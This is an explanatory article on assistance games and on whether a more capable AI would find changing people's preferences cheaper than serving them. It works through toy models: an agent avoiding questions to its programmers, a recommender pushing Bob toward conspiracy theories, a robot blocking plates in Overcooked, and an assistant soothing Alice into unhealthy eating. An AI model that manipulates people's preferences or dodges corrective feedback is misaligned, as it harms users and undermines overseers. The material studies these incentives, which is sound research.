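# Would a more capable AI find it cheaper to change what people want than to give it to them?

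## What is an assistance game, and what does it assume about human preferences?

Preference influence is a problem for AI systems that are rewarded for satisfying people. Such a system can raise its reward by getting better at supplying what a person wants, or by shifting what the person wants toward something easier to supply. Suppose developers score a cooking assistant on how satisfied the diner is at the end of the evening. The diner likes cake, which takes skill to bake and sometimes fails to rise. The assistant can get the same score by learning to bake cake well or by learning that a few remarks about sugar, or about how popular toast has become, lead the diner to ask for toast, which it makes perfectly every time.

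The dispute is over whether persuasion becomes the cheaper route as AI systems pull ahead of the people they work for. Much of the theory starts from the assistance game, a mathematical model of a person and a machine working toward a goal that only the person knows at the start. In its usual form the game has no room for the toast strategy, because nothing the machine does can alter the person's preferences. (Whether a real machine built on such a model would therefore have no reason to try is a separate matter.)

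### Agents, rewards and preferences

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats and corporations as well as robots. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed so far. A reward is a number that scores each step, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns from the rewards its actions bring, searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The horizon is the number of future steps included in that total. A cooking assistant with a horizon of one dinner counts only tonight's satisfaction, while one with a horizon of a year counts satisfaction over 365 dinners. Many models use a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, instead of a sharp cut-off. A reward t steps away is then multiplied by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward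 now.

A diner may switch her order from cake to toast without changing her preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes mental states about how the world ought to be, such as preferences, from beliefs, which are about how the world is. If the diner orders toast because the assistant told her the eggs had gone off, she has changed her belief and kept her preference. If she orders it because the oven takes too long, only her behaviour has changed. Her preference has changed if she would still choose toast when she knew all the facts and had a good cake in front of her.

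These cases are hard to tell apart from the outside. Economists often infer preferences from choices, and philosophers more often ask people directly, but choices reflect mistakes as well as wants, and answers change with the wording of the question. Franklin and colleagues also cite a formal result from 2018 showing that an observer cannot infer from observation both what someone prefers and how rationally they pursue it without adding normative assumptions. People act on their preferences, but they also come to prefer what they have been doing, so someone who eats toast for a month because it is quick may end up liking it.

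Here, "influence" means a change in someone's preferences from how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. For example, if a diner was about to tire of cake anyway, that change is not influence.

### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the assistance game its standard form, under the name in their title. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out someone's reward function from their behaviour. As a recipe for a helpful machine it has two flaws. The smaller one is that a robot that adopts the reward function it has inferred ends up wanting coffee for itself in the morning, when its job was to bring the coffee to someone. The larger one is that the method treats the human as an expert going about a task alone, which leaves out explaining, demonstrating and answering questions.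 So the authors turned the problem into a game for two players with a single payoff. It consists of:

- a set of world states s (what is in the pantry, what is in the oven);
- a set of actions for the human, aᴴ, and another for the robot, aᴿ;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the two actions;
- a set Θ of possible preference parameters, where a single parameter θ fixes how the human scores every outcome;
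- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the same number for both players;
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), the probability distribution from which the starting state and θ come, and which both players know;
- a discount factor γ.

The game begins with a random draw of s₀ and θ from the prior. The human, also called the principal, sees θ, but the robot does not. At each step, both players observe the state, act, see each other's action and collect the shared reward. The transition rule then produces the next state. Because the players share a payoff, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without a programmer having to specify either as a goal.

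### One round of learning

The 2016 paper gives a small example in which a human wants some mix of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. Then the robot makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each, and the game ends.

The robot starts with a uniform prior, treating every value of θ as equally likely. Suppose it knows that the human makes two staples when θ is below ⅓, one of each when θ is between ⅓ and ⅔, and two paperclips when θ is above ⅔. It sees the human make two staples. It then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, which rules out values from ⅓ upward and leaves the rest equally likely, with a mean of ⅙. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no more evidence to come does best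 by acting as if θ were equal to that mean. At θ = ⅙, 90 staples are worth 75, the even batch is worth 50 and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes staples.

The human can do better than act naturally, though. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that expects this behavior then makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have made the even batch, worth 50. The human would lose 0.02 at the start and gain about 4 later. The human's actions in an assistance game therefore partly serve to inform the robot about θ. At the best equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, while a human working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

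### Why make the machine uncertain?

The philosophy behind the assistance game comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped invent it. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

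Russell's target is what the essay calls the standard model, in which designers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. That works on a chessboard. In the world at large nobody can write the objective down completely, and a capable machine with a slightly wrong one has reason to gather resources and to fend off anyone who tries to interfere. A machine that is unsure of its objective has reason to treat interference as information. (It also has some reason to let people switch it off, though that result comes with conditions.)

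Uncertainty about the objective makes no difference if the machine can learn nothing more about it. As the essay points out, such a machine can average over the objectives it considers possible and pursue the average as though it were certain. The staple robot does this once the human has moved. Russell's proposal differs from the standard model in that the machine keeps getting evidence from the person.

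The quality of that flow depends on its source. The same essay, written by one of the framework's developers, lists the "plasticity of human preferences" among the unsolved problems. This includes the toast problem, the practical question of how to keep AI systems from having an incentive to make preferences easier to satisfy.

### Where preferences stay fixed

The game assumes that the human's preferences, θ, don't change. It draws θ once, at the start, and the transition rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) produces a new state s′ but no new θ. The 2016 definition calls the members of Θ "static reward parameters" to distinguish them from the changing state. In this game, the cooking assistant may still talk about toast all evening, and the talk can alter the state of the kitchen and what the diner does. But a diner whose θ favors cake at the start will still score the meal by that preference at the end.

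*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lifts the restriction with a small change to the transition rule, which becomes T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ). Tomorrow's preferences now depend on today's preferences and on what the AI does. Here θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates an outcome, including beliefs and emotions as well as tastes, so lying about the eggs and slowly cultivating a taste for toast both change θ.

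Modellers had good reason to keep θ fixed, because "the best policy" then has a definite meaning, namely the policy that scores highest by that θ. If θ can change, a person who loves cake on Monday and toast on Friday may rank the same policies differently on the two days, and someone has to decide which ranking counts. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every θ the person could come to have. They add that θ can always be included in the world state in theory, but that doing so doesn't settle which ranking counts.

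Assuming fixed preferences also simplifies learning. The robot is estimating a hidden quantity, θ, that doesn't change, so an observation from the first day is just as informative on the hundredth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can discard the history of the interaction and keep only the current state and its current belief about θ, without reducing the best result it can achieve. Problems with two cooperating agents and private information are generally very hard to solve, but this one reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, where the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. If the robot could change θ, its own actions would alter the quantity it was trying to estimate.

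The assumption that preferences are fixed is false as a description of people, and few who use it would disagree. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects the evidence from psychology and economics. Hunger and arousal change how people weigh risk and delay. After a difficult choice, people tend to rate the option they took more highly and the one they rejected less highly, especially if their original preference was weak. People also favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Some of this is compatible with a fixed θ, because reward also depends on the state, so "soup when ill, cake otherwise" can be a single unchanging preference. A taste that forms through interaction with the assistant is harder to fit, and Kanwal and Tran put the most weight on such cases.

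### The assumption in current work

Recent research on assistance games has focused on making them solvable at scale, and it still treats θ as something that the assistant cannot change. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious system so far, an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Here θ is the finished house, block by block. The game samples it from a collection of designs at the start of each episode, shows it to the human and hides it from the assistant. A correct block earns both players +1 and a wrong one −1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals.

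The assistant's neural network predicts what kind of block belongs at each position in the grid and what the human will do next. A search procedure uses both predictions to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. In tests with a simulated human and unfamiliar houses, the assistant placed about 27% of the structure and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. It also responded to corrections, so when it had built the walls too high and the player knocked out one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

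Those are good results on a task where the fixed-preference assumption is close to true. To train their models, the researchers recorded people building houses from a transparent blueprint shown in the game, so no helper could persuade them to build a different house. Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how the method might train language models. A written task description would serve as θ, one model would play the human with that task, and another would judge at the end whether the task was done. The description is again fixed before the conversation starts. In real conversations people often work out what they want as they talk, so the assumption would matter far more there than it does in Minecraft.

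*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) also draws θ once and lets the transition rule change only the world. It studies how a robot can misread a preference that never changes. A human and a robot are stacking blocks toward one of two shapes. At a certain point, the first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second can take it at the side or on top. Suppose the robot interprets every move as if the human were working alone. If it starts more than two-thirds confident in the second shape, it will build that shape whatever the human does next. The paper's remedy is a robot that treats the move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the second shape could have placed the block on top, so the robot can infer from a single block at the side that the human wants the first.

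*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) goes further than other recent work toward handling preferences that change. It presents learning algorithms for a game that runs for T rounds, with a possibly different θ in each. The human sees the round's θ and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both collect the reward. The paper measures success by regret, the gap between what the pair earned and a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight would have earned. Regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero, and it shrinks faster if the human and assistant agree on a code beforehand. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, and theorists believe they are different.

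All of this assumes that "nature", the game theorist's name for whatever sets the preferences, fixes the whole sequence of θs before the first round. The diner may want cake on Monday and toast on Tuesday, but Tuesday's preference was settled before the assistant said anything.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that some such restriction is necessary. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the human has only two signals, and the pair scores a point when the assistant names the right preference. In hindsight, some fixed code for matching signals to preferences would have been right in at least two-thirds of the rounds. But an adversary that chooses each preference in response to the pair's play can limit them to being right in half. The pair then falls short of the best fixed code by at least a sixth of the rounds, however long they play.

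That proof lets an adversary choose the preferences, but a diner whose taste drifts toward whatever is served isn't adversarial. The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every way preferences might respond to past play, but leaves open whether an assistant could learn the milder ways, such as this drift. Regret is still a problem in these milder cases, because it compares the diner and assistant with the best policy for the preferences that actually occurred. If the diner comes to prefer toast because the assistant makes nothing else, the assistant's regret stops growing after the first few evenings.

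## Why would greater capability make changing people cheaper than serving them?

An assistant that is able to turn a diner's love of cake into a love of toast still needs a reason to bother. The argument that growing capability supplies the reason has four premises:

1. The objective scores the AI by preferences that the AI's own actions can alter.
2. Some of the preferences it could bring about are easier to satisfy than the ones people have now.
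3. The cost of bringing them about falls as the AI becomes more capable.
4. The AI finds the route with the higher score and takes it.

The premises don't quite support the conclusion that a capable enough AI will change people's wants instead of meeting them. Under Premise 3, greater capability makes changing people easier than it used to be. But the conclusion requires changing people to be easier than serving them, and greater capability makes serving them easier too.

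### How the argument took shape

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard gave an early version of premise 4 in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He warns against thinking of manipulation as a drive that AI systems might have. An agent will lie to people or manipulate them only if doing so raises its utility, the number it is built to maximise. So the cooking assistant could manipulate diners without wanting power over them, as long as its score goes up when they ask for toast.

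Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, showed how an agent that is still learning its goals can come to favour the easier one. In his example, an agent gives even odds to two theories of what it ought to do: bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which theory is right. Suppose it already expects them to answer "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, each death still counts for half a point, so three deaths score 1.5, and it therefore avoids the question. If it had no idea which answer was coming, it would ask, because asking would be worth 2 on average (one cake half the time, three deaths the other half). The problem arises when the agent can predict how an answer will change its goals.

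The answer the agent tries to get confirmed depends on which option is easier to carry out. Armstrong notes that if the agent could bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would be very keen to get someone to confirm "cake" and would give up some utility to arrange it. In a variant, the agent doesn't yet know which option is the easy one. It will still avoid a reliable source who is about to tell it that the right option is the hard one, because hearing this would lower its expected score from 1.5 to 1.

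Nobody's preferences change in this example. The programmers may have favoured cake throughout, and the agent controls only the evidence it receives. But Armstrong also lists ways an advanced agent with a good model of people could get the answers it wanted. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, ask leading questions, or pick hypothetical cases that tend to draw out a particular reaction. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten people. Some of these tactics would probably change what people want as well as what they report, because people often form a preference at the moment someone asks for it, as Kanwal and Tran document.

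A later forum post by Armstrong, *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, concerns the people themselves rather than the agent's evidence. An AI told to "satisfy human preferences" might treat this as an instruction to maximise any set of values that the human agrees to. It would then do best if the human agreed to whichever values it finds easiest to score highly on. This is close to premises 1 and 2 above.

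Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) brought the idea to a wide audience with an example from social media. Content-selection algorithms typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the site shows. Russell claims that the solution is to change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", rather than the obvious strategy of showing people things they like. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* calls this claim bold and surprising. A predictable user is easier to serve, and Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The algorithm in this example does not need to be cleverer than its users. The example includes premises 1, 2 and 4, with predictability in place of ease, but leaves out the link to capability.

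Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper that let θ change, credit Russell's book with the general point and give a more personal example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than continually encouraging good habits. It therefore soothes her and supports the unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. An objective based on what she wanted on the day of her request would give the same conduct a lower score. Premise 1 is therefore true of some objectives and false of others.

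Russell did not consider such outcomes acceptable. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, points to a passage in Russell's book that warns against the temptation to engineer human preferences with AI. According to a reader's summary, *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, the book proposes to prevent this by having the machine optimise people's actual preferences instead of a proxy for them. The reader was unconvinced, and Alice's case supports that doubt. Optimising actual preferences would stop an assistant from faking signs of satisfaction, but it would not prevent a case like Alice's, because her satisfaction is real.

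Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) later observed in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system's incentive to change people depends on how much power it has over them. If its outputs hardly affect anyone, changing people is impossible or too difficult to be worthwhile. If it can influence people easily, it will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward usually depends in some way on what they do. Posts on AI safety forums also conclude that the risk grows with capability, and a workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, says AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* provides some supporting evidence, citing a study in which persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute.

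Carroll, Chan and colleagues also give reasons to doubt premise 4. A system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data, training or capacity, or because training settled on a decent strategy and missed a better one. Developers work to remove most of these obstacles for other reasons, so premise 4 probably becomes more plausible as systems improve.

### A model with two costs

The missing comparison is easier to see with numbers. The model here is this reference's own illustration, and the figures are invented.

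An AI can serve people's existing preferences or pay a one-off cost to change them. Let H be the horizon, in steps. Let S be the net reward per step from serving, A the net reward per step after a change, and C the cost of making the change. Serving earns H × S in total, and changing earns H × A − C. Changing is therefore the better route when

H × (A − S) > C.

In the cooking case, S is low when the cakes often fail to rise, and C covers everything the assistant loses while it works on the diner, such as a few evenings of irritation and some risk that she switches it off. Both rewards are net of upkeep, so A is lower if the diner's love of cake keeps coming back and the assistant has to keep working on her. A and H are both set to 10 throughout.

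| AI | S | C | Total from serving | Total from changing | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 | 80 | 40 | 20 | Serve |
| Stronger | 7 | 20 | 70 | 80 | Change |
| Very strong | 9.9 | 2 | 99 | 98 | Serve |
| Very strong, with S unable to rise above 8 | 8 | 2 | 80 | 98 | Change |

Between the weak AI and the stronger one, the argument works as its proponents expect. The stronger AI is better at baking, but it has improved even more at persuasion, which favors changing people. The further step to the very strong AI favors serving them again, because although it can change the diner with almost no effort, its cake is so good that it has almost nothing to gain by doing so. The most serious objection to the argument in its simple form is that the capability that makes people easier to change also makes them easier to satisfy.

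As an AI becomes more capable, giving people what they want and changing what they want both get easier, partly because they draw on the same knowledge. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends that models learn what each individual wants, but concedes that such a model would also know which arguments and emotional appeals work best on that person. An assistant that knows exactly why someone loves cake is better able both to bake one she will like and to talk her out of wanting it.

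Dividing C by A − S gives the number of steps a change takes to break even. This is about 13 for the weak AI, 7 for the stronger one and 20 for the very strong one, so with a horizon of 10 only the stronger one would change people. (With a horizon of 25 the very strong AI would too, and Carroll and colleagues prove a related result about long horizons.) If every new generation of AI halved both C and the shortfall A − S, the break-even time would stay the same and capability would make no difference. Greater capability favours changing people if C falls faster than the shortfall, and most securely if the shortfall stops falling while C continues to fall. In the last row of the table, for example, S is stuck at 8, and any AI that can get C below 20 does better by changing people.

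The model treats capability as a single quantity, but real systems are better at some things than others. A chatbot acts almost entirely by talking, so it may be excellent at persuading people but unable to cook or raise anyone's salary. If it has the weak AI's S of 4 and the stronger AI's C of 20, changing people yields 80 and serving them yields 40. That margin is wider than in any row of the table, and it doesn't require an AI that is far ahead of humans in every area. The incentive is strongest when a system is much better at changing what people want than at providing it.

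The choice between a complete change and none is also too stark. Suppose the assistant can shift the diner part of the way, so that she wants toast at a fraction x of dinners and cake at the rest, and suppose this costs C × x². *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025), an economic model of political persuasion, assumes a cost of this general shape, on the grounds that winning over a small group is much easier than transforming a whole society. The assistant now gains H(A − S)x − Cx², which is largest at x = H(A − S)/2C, or at x = 1 if that figure is above 1. The weak AI shifts 37.5% of dinners to toast, the stronger one 75% and the very strong one 25%, so the amount of change still rises and then falls with capability. With S stuck at 8, the very strong AI shifts all of them. None of the four AIs leaves the diner entirely alone, because a small enough shift costs less than it gains.

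### What could keep the gap open

The service ceiling is the highest reward an AI can get by satisfying people's original preferences, however capable it becomes. If the ceiling is as high as A, a capable enough AI has little or nothing to gain from changing what people want. This is true of many everyday requests. If someone wants a document translated or a train ticket booked, the AI can do exactly that, and it would not earn noticeably more reward by making them want something else.

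Scarcity further limits how well an AI can do by giving people what they want. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists positional goods, whose value depends on having more than other people, among the open problems for machines that serve many people at once. Suppose 100 employees all want to be among the ten best paid, and an AI scores 10 for each one who gets what they want and 0 for each one who doesn't. However capable the AI is, it can't average more than 1 per employee while they all want this. If it persuaded all of them to stop comparing salaries, the average could reach 10.

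Conflicting wants have a similar effect. In Kunievsky's model, an elite wants a policy that needs majority support, and it can pay to move public opinion. In the final period of the simplest version, the elite leaves opinion alone if the majority already agrees or if persuasion would cost more than the policy is worth. Otherwise it moves support to exactly one half, which is just enough. If the cost grows with the square of the shift, an elite that can afford to move opinion by 10 percentage points can afford 20 once AI has cut the cost to a quarter, so some elites that would have accepted the public's view now change it. Nothing in the model offsets the falling cost as a rising S would, because the elite cannot get its policy by serving the majority better.

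Kunievsky also finds that an elite unsure which policy it will want next has a reason to keep public opinion close to an even split, where it is easy to swing either way. Influencing people now is useful partly because it makes them easier to influence later. Armstrong's forum post describes an extreme version of this, in which the AI turns someone into a "yes-man" who agrees to anything it suggests. A yes-man is satisfied whatever the AI does, so premise 2 is hard to deny for any AI that can produce one.

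Conflicts within one person can also limit how fully an AI can satisfy their wants. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered, with immediate urges, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values all present at once and sometimes in conflict. For example, Alice wants fast food now but also wants to be someone who eats well. An assistant that satisfies either want leaves the other unmet, but it can remove the conflict by making her care less about her health.

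No one can meet some wants, such as having a dead parent back, and getting help would defeat the purpose of other wants. A perfect cake from a machine doesn't serve someone who wants to become a good baker by her own efforts. It's hard to estimate how many wants are like this, but many of the things people care about most involve other people's choices or their own achievements, and an AI can't simply supply either.

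If the objective subtracts the expense of serving people, as a company's accounts would, a gap can also open simply because the original preference is more expensive to satisfy than the replacement. A perfect cake that costs 2 to make then has a ceiling of 8, while toast that costs almost nothing stays near 10. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* describes a commercial form of this, in which a system gradually shifts users toward wants that suit its operator while appearing to serve them. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes direct evidence of commercially motivated preference shaping in deployed systems as limited but the mechanism as plausible, based on experiments on persuasion.

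All of these gaps depend on a choice of scale. A − S compares a score under one set of preferences with a score under another, and nothing in the diner's mind determines how many points of toast equal a point of cake. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* points out that designers can stretch or shrink the score attached to each set of values, which changes the values the AI prefers people to hold. If contented toast-eaters counted for 6 points instead of 10, the stronger AI in the table would go back to baking. The same adjustment wouldn't change the behaviour of an AI that couldn't influence anyone. So designers may create or remove a large incentive to change people through a scaling decision that looked harmless when they tested the system on people whose preferences didn't change.

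### What could keep people expensive to change

Even with a low service ceiling, changing people loses if C stays high enough. In the table's last row, the threshold is 20.

C depends partly on people's own resistance, which varies with the preference. The evidence on difficult choices suggests that weak preferences change most easily, while Kanwal and Tran describe abstract values as relatively persistent. Influence should therefore appear first in unfamiliar decisions and half-formed tastes, where C is low, and only later, if at all, in settled commitments. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also point out that people who don't know a system is trying to influence them can't consent to it and may fail to resist. They add that a long horizon gives a system more opportunities to influence people, since a recommender can't addict anyone in a single step but could shift someone over many small ones.

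People might also get help from their own AI systems. Whether C falls would then depend on the persuader's lead over its targets and their defenders. If an AI improved at everything but the defenders kept pace, it would get better at serving people without finding them any easier to change. Early evidence from shopping is mixed. The 2026 advertising paper cites work by Allouah and colleagues in which AI shopping agents penalised products labelled as sponsored but favoured products that the platform endorsed. Such an agent protects its user against open advertising but may amplify advertising that looks like neutral advice.

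A rival persuader is a limited safeguard, because competition can make people harder to change in the future but does so by changing them now. When two opposed elites alternate in power in Kunievsky's model, each has a reason to push opinion to a position that the other would find hard to reverse.

That leaves detection and punishment. Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) defines a "manipulation externality" as a shift that one agent causes in another's preferences and that nobody has anticipated, priced, compensated or brought under agreed rights. Victims of ordinary externalities such as pollution can complain, but Perrier observes that manipulation changes the standard for judging whether the person is worse off. Alice doesn't complain about her assistant, so a regulator would have to find the problem without her.

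In the cost model, a penalty raises C, the cost of changing people, by its size times the chance of being caught. With S stuck at 8 and a basic cost of 2, a penalty of 100 deters the very strong AI only if the chance of detection is above 6%. If the same progress that lowered the basic cost to 2 also lowered the detection rate to 5%, C would be 7, and changing people would again cost less than serving them. Perrier's analysis concerns economies in which some AI systems greatly exceed the ability of institutions to verify what they do and respond in time.

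## When does an AI's objective reward changing people?

In the earlier dinner example, the assistant got 10 points per dinner once the diner had come to prefer toast. That assumes dinners are scored by her new preference. If they are still scored by her old preference for cake, even perfect toast scores poorly, and the assistant gains nothing by persuading her. In the 2024 model from Carroll and colleagues, designers must specify which preferences count at each step, and that choice determines whether the AI is rewarded for influencing people.

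The model is a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent acts step by step, the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and one fixed reward function scores every step. A DR-MDP uses the transition rule introduced earlier, in which the AI's action can change θ as well as the world, and has a separate reward function R(s, a, s′; θ) for each θ the person could come to have.

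The person takes no actions in this model, and the AI doesn't have to infer θ. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers already know every reward function the person could have and how each of the AI's actions would change it, which is more than any real developer knows. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusions, because ignorance of what people want can't explain any problem that remains.

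Any version of the person can score any step, including steps at which they are a different version. A sober person can object to a drink that the same person will be glad of at midnight. Under real-time reward, the AI maximises

R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + … + R(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H; θ_H₋₁),

so the preferences a person has at each step score that step. Initial reward uses θ₀ throughout. These are two of eight objectives that the paper compares. Real-time reward is close to what recommender systems maximise when they learn by reinforcement, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

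### Influence compared with doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing an AI's policy with an "inaction policy", under which the AI does nothing at every step. Under inaction, each sequence of preferences the person might go through, θ₀, θ₁ and so on up to the horizon, has some probability. An AI influences the person if its own policy changes these probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

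The word "every" makes this a strict test. If the cooking assistant could score 99 either by baking or by persuading the diner, it would have no influence incentive, because one of its best policies doesn't influence the diner. Carroll, Chan and colleagues used a looser definition in 2023, under which a system has an incentive for any behaviour that raises its reward in training. An assistant that gains a little from persuasion but more from baking has an incentive to persuade under the looser definition but not the stricter one.

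The 2024 definition is very broad in another respect, because it includes side effects. Suppose an objective rewards an AI only for acting unpredictably. If its random actions might alter someone's preferences, the objective creates an influence incentive under this definition, even though the altered preferences earn the AI nothing. In earlier work based on causal diagrams, this would count as an accident. The broad definition suits a designer who wants to know whether people will change. But the argument that AI systems will find it easier to change what people want than to provide it depends on a narrower kind of influence, in which the change itself raises the AI's score.

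Influence in this sense can be good or bad. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately cultivate fairness and self-control, and that public health programmes try to change what smokers want.

"Doing nothing" can also be hard to define, since a news feed has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranks items by users' votes would show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A different default would change which feeds count as influencing their readers.

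### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has a person called Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can either show him some or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes a believer, or remains one. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. His score for each step depends on which state he is in when the AI acts:

| Bob's state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
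|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | +100 |

The figures for inaction come from an appendix, which describes a mathematically identical example about a personal trainer and gives its rewards in full.

Suppose the AI maximises real-time reward. On the first step Bob is in his natural state, so showing him conspiracy theories scores −100. By the second step he is a believer, and more of the same scores +100. The third step scores another +100. The totals are:

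| Horizon | Never show them | Show them at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 200 |

No mixture of the two policies beats the better one at any of these horizons, so influence is optimal when the horizon is at least three steps. Over H steps, influence earns 100H − 200 and inaction earns 10H, which matches the cost model with A = 100, S = 10 and C = 200. (An appendix table in the paper lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, but the rewards above and the paper's main text both put the threshold at three steps.) Under initial reward, natural Bob would score every exposure at −100, so the AI would leave him alone at any horizon.

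In the personal trainer version, Diana is tired and doesn't want the AI to nudge her to exercise, but she is glad of it once she has started. The numbers are the same, so real-time reward again favours influence from the third step. Many people would welcome this result and object to the one for Bob. The two cases are mathematically identical, so a designer who wants the AI to treat them differently has to add a judgment about which changes are legitimate.

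A defender of real-time reward might reply that natural Bob's score is wrong. If he would hate to spend years as a believer, his −100 should grow with the number of years at stake, and then the AI would never gain reward by influencing him. Carroll and colleagues answer that believing Bob could raise his score in response, and the two Bobs would keep escalating forever. The objection does raise the problem of scale that also affects the cost model, since the result adds up points from two versions of Bob.

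In another example from the paper, a person starts out scoring inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. As with Bob, inaction undoes the change. Both versions of the person prefer inaction by 5 points, so the designers have no disagreement to settle. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50, while influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping earns 185. Real-time reward favours influence because the changed person scores both actions higher. An AI can therefore have an influence incentive even when no version of the person wants the influence.

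An AI can also change what someone wants without persuading them, just by getting in their way. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping someone in the video game *Overcooked*, where players put onions into pots and carry the finished soups to a counter. The person earns a small bonus for each task they enjoy, and doing a task makes them enjoy it more. Someone who cares only about delivering soup starts with a taste for onion work of 0, which rises to ½ after one onion, ¾ after a second and ⅞ after a third. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so a person who loves onion work can earn three bonuses per soup, compared with one for a person who loves delivering. A robot maximising real-time reward therefore has reason to block the plates until the person gives up and starts on the onions, which makes them easier to satisfy.

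### A guarantee for long horizons

Theorem 1 in the same paper gives a general condition under which real-time reward creates an influence incentive. It covers a person who starts with preferences θ and can change irreversibly to θ′, but only if the AI takes a particular action in a particular state it can reach. The model is deterministic and has finitely many states and actions.

The theorem compares long-run averages. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns over an endless run starting from state s and preferences θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the change. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

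r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ) > ε,

where the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never changes the person. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the AI can average more per step with the changed person than it ever could with the original one, then once the horizon is long enough, all of its best policies change the person.

The proof builds a policy that goes straight to the right state, makes the change and then follows π. Any loss along the way is a fixed amount, L. After h steps, the policy's lead over one that leaves the person alone is roughly h times the difference in averages, minus L. The loss per step is L/h, which shrinks to zero as h grows. For example, a loss of 1,000 points is 10 points per step over 100 steps, but only 0.01 points per step over 100,000. The difference in averages doesn't shrink, so it eventually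 outweighs any fixed loss. The averages always exist because a finite model without randomness must eventually enter a repeating loop, and each loop has a definite average.

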